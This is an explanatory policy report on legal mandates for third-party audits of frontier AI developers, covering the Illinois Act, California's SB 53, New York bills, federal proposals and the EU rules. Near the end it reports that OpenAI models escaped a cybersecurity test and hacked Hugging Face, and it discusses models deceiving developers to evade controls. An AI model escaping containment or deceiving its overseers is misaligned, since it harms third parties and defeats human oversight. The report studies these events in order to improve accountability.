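# Should AI audits be required by law? Audit mandates, auditor access and accountability

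## What an AI audit is and how it can hold a developer to account

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI model or its developer's practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Accountants have long checked companies' books in a similar way, and laboratories have long tested consumer products before they go on sale. Outsiders also examine advanced AI models, but largely on the developers' terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for a private auditing industry, that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

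### Models, weights and frameworks

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers inside that function. During training, a computer runs the model on vast quantities of examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Nobody can yet predict everything a model will do by examining its weights, so people have to test it. Anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model. Some developers publish their weights (open-weight models), while others keep them on their own servers and give customers access only through an app or a programming interface (closed-weight models).

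Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. A developer might fine-tune a model to write better code or to refuse requests for help with weapons. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, a test result describes only the version tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes the model or the software around it.

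US laws and bills on the most advanced systems mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They also rely heavily on frontier AI frameworks, documents in which developers set out their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the final law, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

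The same text lists ten subjects that a framework has to cover. The developer has to describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews the thresholds and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The framework also has to cover the security of unreleased weights, the response to safety incidents, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using the company's models internally. The other subjects are outside standards, internal governance and revisions to the framework itself. Because the developer writes the framework, an auditor who checks compliance with it is checking whether the developer has kept its own promises.

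### What separates an audit from other checks

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, observes that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably and so have mismatched expectations of the result. CDT's shorter overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI.

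Criteria are the main way to tell these activities apart. ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and determining how far it satisfies the audit criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces this definition on its page *Audit*. Without criteria, an auditor may still learn a great deal but cannot find the company in breach of anything.

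An evaluation, by contrast, is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of models and of the organisations that run them.) For example, a tester might put 300 virology questions to a model and count the correct answers. The score describes the model, and it becomes part of an audit when someone checks whether it crosses the developer's own threshold and whether the developer then did what it had promised in its framework. Some audits need no evaluation. An auditor who wants to know which employees can copy the weights can read access logs without testing the model.

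Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, draws a similar distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. Capability tests and attempts to break a model's safeguards generate facts. Reviewing a developer's own risk report, as the testing organisation METR did with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, is analysing evidence. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills seem so different, and criticises *Frontier AI Auditing* for not separating them. *Frontier AI Auditing* does call for auditors to have both kinds of expertise, through subcontractors or consortia if necessary. A legislature that requires audits needs to know which activity it is requiring. Otherwise it may get test scores with no verdict, or a verdict based entirely on the developer's own tests.

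Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people try to provoke a model into harmful outputs or find its weak points. Bogen points out that it serves two different purposes. An organiser looking for unforeseen harms wants a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own approach. Specialists following a fixed protocol may be better at testing whether a particular safeguard works, and their results can be used directly as audit evidence.

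A certification is a formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a standard. Certifiers often rely on an audit before issuing one, but an audit report can also list failings and leave readers to weigh them. A government inspection can look much like an audit to the company being inspected, and the ISO notes count government agencies among the bodies that conduct third-party audits. But an inspector acts for the state under statutory powers, and the agency can often follow up with an order. A private auditor has access only because a contract or a law obliges the company to grant it.

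Outside assessors can also work for a developer without auditing it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessors who design a specialised test or add capacity when a developer's own testers have too much work. This work helps the developer but does little to check the developer's claims.

### First-, second- and third-party audits

The ISO notes sort audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself or pays someone to do so, mainly for its own management. The auditors should at least not be responsible for the activity they examine. A second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. A bank, for instance, might check a developer's security before it lets the developer's model handle client data. Third-party auditors are external and independent, which for AI means they are not the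 developer or its customers or affiliates.

Internal auditors know where the records are, and a customer that audits a developer can take its business elsewhere. But people who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders, as the NTIA, a US telecommunications policy agency, noted in *Independent Evaluations*, and companies often keep internal results private. Customers check what matters to them, which may have little to do with anyone else's safety. Proposals for compulsory audits therefore usually mean third-party audits, though these vary in how independent they are. Bogen's tests of independence are whether the developer controls which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings anyone else can see.

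### Accountability as a relation with three steps

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also applies to companies. It is narrower than the everyday meaning, since people often use "accountability" as a term of praise for openness or good conduct, and it is precise enough to check whether accountability exists in a given case.

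Much of what is called accountability fails this test. A developer that publishes a safety report voluntarily has no obligation to explain itself to anyone. Bovens argues that transparency in general also falls short, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition needs the last step. Bovens includes it, arguing that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The forum need not use those sanctions, and consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun's view is closer to Bovens's than this quotation suggests, since Kun also counts groups that audit developers and publicise the results among those who can hold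 developers to account.

An audit serves the information step. A developer knows far more about its model than any regulator does, and regulators otherwise receive its account unchecked. The auditor checks that account against the developer's records and reports how far they support it. This also prepares the judgement, because a finding that the company broke its own rules is already a limited verdict. Somebody else still has to decide whether the breach matters and what to do about it. Bovens does list auditors among the forums to which public bodies answer. But even public audit offices, which can expose waste and recommend improvements, usually cannot enforce those recommendations, so Parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the agency.

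*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the NTIA under the Biden administration, describes AI accountability as a chain in which disclosure and access support audits and other evaluations, which in turn support liability, regulation and market pressure. But *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and Ojewale, 2024) looked at audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, consultants and campaigners, and found that in practice only a subset led to the accountability outcomes people wanted.

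Two cases in Bogen's report show how an audit can have consequences for a developer. In the Gender Shades study, researchers measured how often commercial face-analysis systems misjudged people of different genders and skin tones. The researchers had no power to order changes, but they reported that the study led three major providers to substantially reduce the differences in error rates. In the second case, the US Department of Justice required Meta, as part of a settlement of claims of discrimination in housing advertisements, to hire an outside reviewer to check its advertising system against metrics in the settlement.

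### The six parts of an audit requirement

A law that requires audits has to settle six things:

- Coverage: which developers and models need an audit, and how often.
- Criteria: what the auditor measures them against.
- Access: what the auditor may see.
- Independence: who may act as auditor, and on what terms.
- Reporting: what the auditor must write down, and who gets to read it.
- Sanction: what can happen to the developer afterwards.

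The example of an invented developer, Northmoor, illustrates how they fit together. Its rules come from the engrossed Illinois text, except for the publication deadline and the penalties, which come from the lawyers' summaries of the signed Act.

Northmoor took in $600 million last year, above the $500 million threshold for a large developer. It trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold for a frontier model, and later spent another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning. The Illinois text counts both, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes this a frontier model, and Northmoor needs an audit every year. Brundage and colleagues would instead define the boundary by capability, including any model no more than about a year behind the state of the art, regardless of how much computing it took.

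Northmoor promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The law obliges Northmoor to follow its framework, so a compliance audit checks whether it ran the test. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to control the risk, including whether the test is any good and whether the danger threshold is too high. Readers of a clean compliance report may easily assume that the auditor made that judgement as well. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the public's belief that an audit guarantees more than the auditor's mandate covers. Loose criteria also cause disputes over method. Bogen describes an outside monitor of the lending company Upstart who reached an impasse with the company over how to decide whether a less discriminatory and equally accurate lending model existed.

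Northmoor's auditor asks for the unredacted framework, the test logs and the release approvals. The company must provide whatever the audit reasonably requires, though it may insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises and take no notes. The logs show a test on 3 March, more fine-tuning on 10 March and the release on 14 March, so nobody tested the version that customers received. No outsider could have discovered this by chatting with the model.

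Northmoor pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, so the auditor can report the missed test without putting its fee at risk. In its report, the auditor describes the missed test as a material deviation, gives the company's explanation, and recommends a new test after every round of fine-tuning. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Northmoor must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency.

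The auditor's part ends there. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. The attorney general may decide that an untested release is a violation and go to court. If not, any consequence will have to come from Northmoor's customers and the press, who can read the published report.

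## Which laws require an audit of AI models, as of December 2026

No frontier AI developer in the United States is yet legally required to hire an outside auditor. The first such requirement takes effect in Illinois on 1 January 2028, though no company has to comply until 90 days after it first meets the law's definition of a large developer. California and New York regulate these developers without requiring an audit, and Congress has passed no law on the subject. EU law requires outside checks of some high-risk uses of AI and allows the European Commission to evaluate the largest models itself, but it does not require the developers of those models to commission an audit. Audits of narrower algorithms are already required for hiring tools in New York City and for the largest online platforms in the EU.

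Several developers may have auditors long before 2028. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies set that deadline with President Trump's AI task force on 3 December, as part of an existing accord. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it dates from 29 September and carries no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that fails to hire an auditor by 31 December will not have broken any law.

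### The Illinois Act

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 despite what Skadden describes as the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. From 1 January 2027, developers must report serious safety incidents and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must also file a statement of who owns them. The duties to publish a frontier AI framework and to have an annual audit take effect on 1 January 2028.

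A developer needs an audit only if, like Northmoor, it used more than 10^26 operations for a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly counts affiliates' revenue too, so a small laboratory owned by a large company is likely to exceed the revenue threshold. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up could raise several billion dollars and train a frontier model without needing an audit until its annual revenue passed $500 million. Until then, it would still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

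The revenue test is based on the previous year's revenue, so the companies subject to the audit duty can change every January. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

The framework duty and the audit duty start on the same day, so an auditor who began work in the first week of January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine. The Act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for completing the audit. The 30-day publication period starts only when the developer receives the report, so the public may well see nothing from the first audit until late 2028 or even 2029.

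No Illinois city can fill the gap in the meantime, because the Act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

The Act also requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers can follow instead of the Act. To qualify, a federal document must set standards for incident reporting at least roughly as strict as those of Illinois, though it need not require developers to report incidents to the state. It must also require independent third-party audits, on terms substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter, and be intended to address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.

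A developer that wants to use this route declares so to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and treats a breach of that standard as a breach of the Illinois Act. Illinois could therefore enforce federal audit rules against a developer that had chosen them. No federal law currently requires an audit of frontier models, so the clause has nothing to apply to. The White House accord would presumably not qualify, because it requires nothing.

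### Audit clauses that California and New York dropped

California considered such a duty before Illinois did. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million, to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, while smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

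Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state bills after the veto of SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over that bill. The paper's three main examples, from California, New York and Michigan, would all have required large developers to publish their safety protocols.

In July 2025, California's new bill, SB 53, still included an annual audit requirement that would start in 2030. The version Governor Newsom signed that September did not. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, and leaves it to the state to find out whether they do.

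Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act also provided for an annual independent audit, but the Act's present text, which the legislature enacted as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, does not. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Three states now have similar laws on frameworks and incidents for large developers, with the same $500 million revenue threshold, but only one of them requires an audit.

A bill now before the New York legislature, S10373, would restore the missing audit requirement. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 15 May 2026, and the State Senate sent it to its Committee on Internet and Technology. Skadden's account of the Illinois Act, written after Pritzker signed it in July, still describes New York as having no audit requirement.

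S10373 would make each large developer hire a "third party verifier" every year to check whether the developer had complied with its own framework. Through 2028, a developer could choose any verifier it had no financial ties to. From 2029, it would have to choose one accredited by the state under regulations due by July 2028. The bill would take effect 30 days after becoming law or, if the RAISE Act was not yet in force by then, 30 days after the RAISE Act took effect. If the bill became law on 15 December 2026, New York's duty would begin on 14 January 2027, almost a year before Illinois's.

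According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have created a system for licensing private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI developers. The version enacted in 2026 only directs a legislative commission to study the idea.

### The bills in Congress

The federal proposals differ in whom they would cover, who would do the checking, and how far they would preempt (override) state laws. For Illinois, preemption matters most, because a federal statute could replace the state's audit requirement with a stricter one, leave it in place, or remove it before any auditor has started work.

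Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 4 June. It would have required large frontier developers, which it defined much as the states do, to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. In a single engagement, the IVO would have done both a compliance audit, to check whether the developer complied with the law, and an adequacy assessment, to judge whether its measures against catastrophic risk were adequate.

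The draft runs to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and its preemption clause had already brought Trahan significant pushback. The clause would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. States could still have enforced general laws and laws on how companies offer and use AI after releasing it. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to most affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill, which was then awaiting signature. It also thought the clause's scope was unclear in some cases. States could probably still enforce a rule on how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but they might not be able to enforce one that forced the company to train the model differently.

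Even so, the clause was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress had considered a year before. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that moratorium from a budget bill.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted in June that nobody had formally introduced the draft. Its sponsors later introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office announced the bill on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* page lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

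The July bill divides the work that the draft gave to a single organisation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "large" developer is one that has trained a frontier model and, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need an annual compliance audit, which an unlicensed auditor could carry out. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need the same audit and continuous assessment by a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. Only the IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough.

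Much of the compliance clause in the July federal bill repeats the Illinois one almost word for word, so an auditor who had prepared for Illinois would find the federal audit familiar. But the two measures would not cover the same companies. Northmoor, the hypothetical developer with $600 million in revenue last year, needs an audit in Illinois. The federal bill would not require one if Northmoor had spent only $700 million on AI over three years. A start-up that had spent a billion dollars on computing, with revenue far below the Illinois threshold, would need only the federal audit.

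The bill would let the Commerce Department raise these thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. This is odd, because the department would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when it reviewed the thresholds. Such improvements are a reason to lower a threshold, since they let developers reach the same capability with less computing and money.

The two kinds of check would also start at different times. Compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, so if the bill became law in March 2027, they would begin in March 2028, two months after those in Illinois. Adequacy assessments would begin a year after the department licensed the first IVO able to do them. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and if it took all 180, no very large developer would have to hire an IVO before the autumn of 2028. The bill sets no deadline for granting the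 first licence, so a slow or reluctant department could delay the assessments indefinitely.

*Congress moves at tech pace* finds that the July bill would preempt state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act. King, who supports the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, reads it much the same way and adds that it would largely spare state rules on how people deploy and use AI. A company like Northmoor would then have no audit requirement, since the federal bill would remove the Illinois duty without replacing it. The Illinois equivalence clause avoids this outcome because it applies only where federal law requires an audit that is about as strict, and because the state's own agency decides whether the federal audit meets that standard.

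Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act, which differs from the July bill on preemption of state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals and reports that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws. The revised bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and an evaluation system that relies on IVOs, and would let the government block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

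Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs but would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The outside assessment would therefore happen before release, whereas the Illinois auditor mostly reviews the past year.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. This is closer to inspection than to audit, since the evaluators would work for the government. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals and the only one with support from both parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

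Even if a federal law left "stronger" state laws in place, people could still dispute which laws qualified. Illinois requires an annual audit of compliance, for example, while the federal law might instead require an IVO to judge adequacy. Someone would have to decide which was stronger, or whether a developer had to satisfy both.

None of these texts is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control.

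### The European Union

People sometimes describe three quite different EU arrangements as AI audits: the conformity assessment of high-risk systems, outside evaluation under a voluntary code, and the European Commission's power to evaluate models. All three fall under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

Conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The high-risk category includes systems for sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Under Article 43, the provider carries out the assessment alone for most of the uses on the Act's list, which makes it a first-party audit in this report's terms. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches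 the CE mark.

Two groups of systems can require an outside assessment. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, must go to a notified body if it has not fully applied the official European standards, or if those standards do not exist. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has approved to assess products. Makers of medical devices and certain other products must use one where existing law on those products requires it. The notified body examines the documentation, issues a certificate and then carries out periodic audits. This compulsory third-party audit covers a particular product, but not the general-purpose model on which the product may run.

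EU legislators have postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As a result, the first compulsory outside checks under the AI Act are due within a month of those in Illinois.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it and to try to break its safeguards, but does not require an outsider to do this.

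The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of that gap. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to using independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but can show compliance in another way. Evaluators also need to assess only the model, so they could do everything the code requires without checking whether the company had kept its own rules.

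Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may use this power when the documents it has requested are not enough to tell whether a developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. Because these evaluations are discretionary, some developers may never face one, whereas the Illinois Act requires every large developer to have an audit each year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

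### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models, built around safety frameworks that developers publish and put into practice. Audits are not yet part of that consensus, and the United Kingdom, China and South Korea do not require outside audits of frontier models either. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release with the developers' consent. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else, though officials review the filing. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January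 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks over the model's life and report the results to the science ministry, but they do not have to hire an auditor.

| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | Is an outside audit compulsory? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes, a yearly compliance audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
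| California: SB 53 | Large developers, with the same two thresholds | No | – |
| New York: RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | No; bill S10373 would add a yearly check | – |
| US: Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Large developers, defined much as in the states | Would be, by a licensed IVO every six months | Within a year of enactment |
| US: FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Large and very large developers, by revenue and AI spending over three years | Would be: a yearly compliance audit, plus IVO assessment for the very large | A year after enactment; for IVOs, a year after the first licence |
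| US: revised FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act (proposals) | Developers of advanced models | Would rely on assessment by IVOs | Not law |
| US: SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers of advanced models | Would use government evaluators | Most measures after 18 months |
| EU: high-risk systems | Providers of listed uses and of AI in regulated products | Only for some biometric systems and some products | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
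| EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | No; outside evaluation under the code is voluntary | – |
| United Kingdom | Developers who agree to testing | No | – |
| China: interim measures on generative AI | Public services that could sway opinion | No; the provider may assess itself | – |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | No | – |

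## What accountability rests on where no audit is required

No frontier AI developer has to open its records to an outside auditor before 2028, unless New York acts sooner. Outsiders still learn a good deal about these companies, criticise them in public and sometimes take them to court. How well this replaces an audit depends on how fully it provides Bovens's three steps of accountability: information about the developer's conduct, a judgement of it, and consequences.

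### What developers publish about themselves

Most public information about a frontier model comes from its developer. The main documents are usually the safety framework and the system card, a report on a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Under California's SB 53, developers also send the state confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that outsiders may struggle to verify what developers report.

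Companies largely decide how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data. Seven companies reported on their own practices for the index, and the researchers searched for public information on the other six, which included Anthropic and xAI. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

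The two averages are not strictly comparable. The researchers scored some companies for the first time and, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* acknowledges, changed the indicators. But part of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy it used for training, and it had stopped by 2025.

Long lists of safety tests may also be less informative than they seem. Wan and colleagues found that most companies report evaluations but often leave out the details needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't rule out that a model scored well because the questions were in its training data.

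### Outside testing on the developer's terms

Some developers also let outsiders test their models before release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared this practice at eight companies in November 2025, using published documents and the companies' survey answers. Five reported outside testing. OpenAI named nine testers for GPT-5, while Google DeepMind and xAI named none.

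The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and added the French company Mistral. It used evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two named testers | One named tester |
| OpenAI | Nine named testers, with access for up to three weeks | Five named organisations and other red-teamers, with access for up to three weeks |
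| Google DeepMind | Testers not named, with access for up to five weeks | Three named testers, with access for up to three weeks |
| Meta | None mentioned | Eight named firms |
| xAI | Testers not named, with access for more than five weeks | Not specified |
| Z.ai | A Chinese state research academy | None commissioned |
| DeepSeek | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | None mentioned |
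| Mistral | Not included | None mentioned |

In about seven months, Meta went from reporting no outside testing to reporting tests by eight firms, while Z.ai's reported testing decreased. A model may have been tested even if the company's documents don't mention it. But a developer that does drop outside testing between one model and the next usually breaks no rule.

A developer that chooses the tester, the scope, the time allowed and what gets published can shape the result without anyone reporting anything false. Suppose Northmoor, the invented developer, hires a cybersecurity firm and no biologists. The firm's report will contain nothing about biological weapons, and readers may take that as good news. Northmoor can ask the firm to attack the model but not to check whether staff followed the safety framework. It can allow two weeks, which is enough to find some weaknesses but perhaps not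 those that take a month to find. Afterwards it can condense 40 pages of findings into a paragraph of its system card.

Real arrangements have some of these features. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and that it has the final say over what goes into the system card. Google DeepMind likewise has the final say over its model cards. According to the November comparison, Google DeepMind's own staff rated the severity of outside testers' findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro and wrote the reports. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely before outsiders finished testing it, so the outside testing could not have prevented an accident during that early use.

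As safeguards, OpenAI shows testers its summaries before release so that they can correct errors, and doesn't tie payment to the results. Some testers, including METR and the British and American government institutes, have no financial ties to OpenAI. METR published its full report on GPT-5, and testers may publish whatever they find by testing the released model independently. These terms make it harder to misreport a test, but they don't show which tests the developer never requested.

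The institute's researchers also looked for something closer to an audit, in which independent experts verify a developer's own dangerous-capability tests and judge its interpretation of the results. They recorded "Not Mentioned" for the flagship models of all nine companies. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk shows that developers occasionally invite this kind of scrutiny. But so far developers have voluntarily undergone many outside evaluations and very few audits.

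### Federal assessments that the public cannot see

President Trump promised a voluntary assessment regime for AI models in an executive order in June 2026. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, reported that by September his administration was facing criticism for keeping the details private.

Secrecy does more damage to a voluntary regime than to a compulsory one. Anyone can read a statute to find out who has to take part, what the assessor checks and what follows from a bad result. If the government keeps the terms of a voluntary scheme private, the public can't tell whether a developer agreed to a thorough examination or a superficial one. Officials may still ask hard questions and press for changes, so the developer could be accountable to them, but Congress, customers and the press would have no way of knowing whether it had ignored the officials' advice.

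The government does have good reasons to keep some results secret. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a dangerous virus would be useful to a terrorist, and companies may share more if they trust officials to keep it confidential. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some government testers prefer not to make their full findings public. These reasons apply much more strongly to test results than to the rules of the scheme. The administration could say which subjects it assesses, and what it does after a bad result, without revealing much sensitive information.

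### California's first year under SB 53

California's SB 53 takes a middle course between voluntary disclosure and compulsory audits. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, because the companies hold much of the expertise. Government bodies are then supposed to verify their claims.

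California has made more progress on trust than on verification. Legislators dropped the audit requirement from the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly analysis. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but conclude that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

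The second of these gaps was exposed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's wording makes this unsurprising. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that losing control of a model, or having its weights stolen, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger.

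The law therefore misses many near misses, which are the chances to learn with the least harm. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and called it a "warning shot". In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This escape had a victim outside OpenAI, so it would have been difficult to keep quiet. If a model escaped a test but never left its developer's own network, the public might never hear about it.

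Employees could still report risks. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies it assessed, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Its reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

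A whistleblower may reveal something that no auditor would have thought to ask about, but only if an employee notices the problem, understands its importance and is willing to risk a well-paid career. A year without complaints may mean that the company behaved well or that nobody was willing to speak up. An auditor examines the records whether or not anyone has complained.

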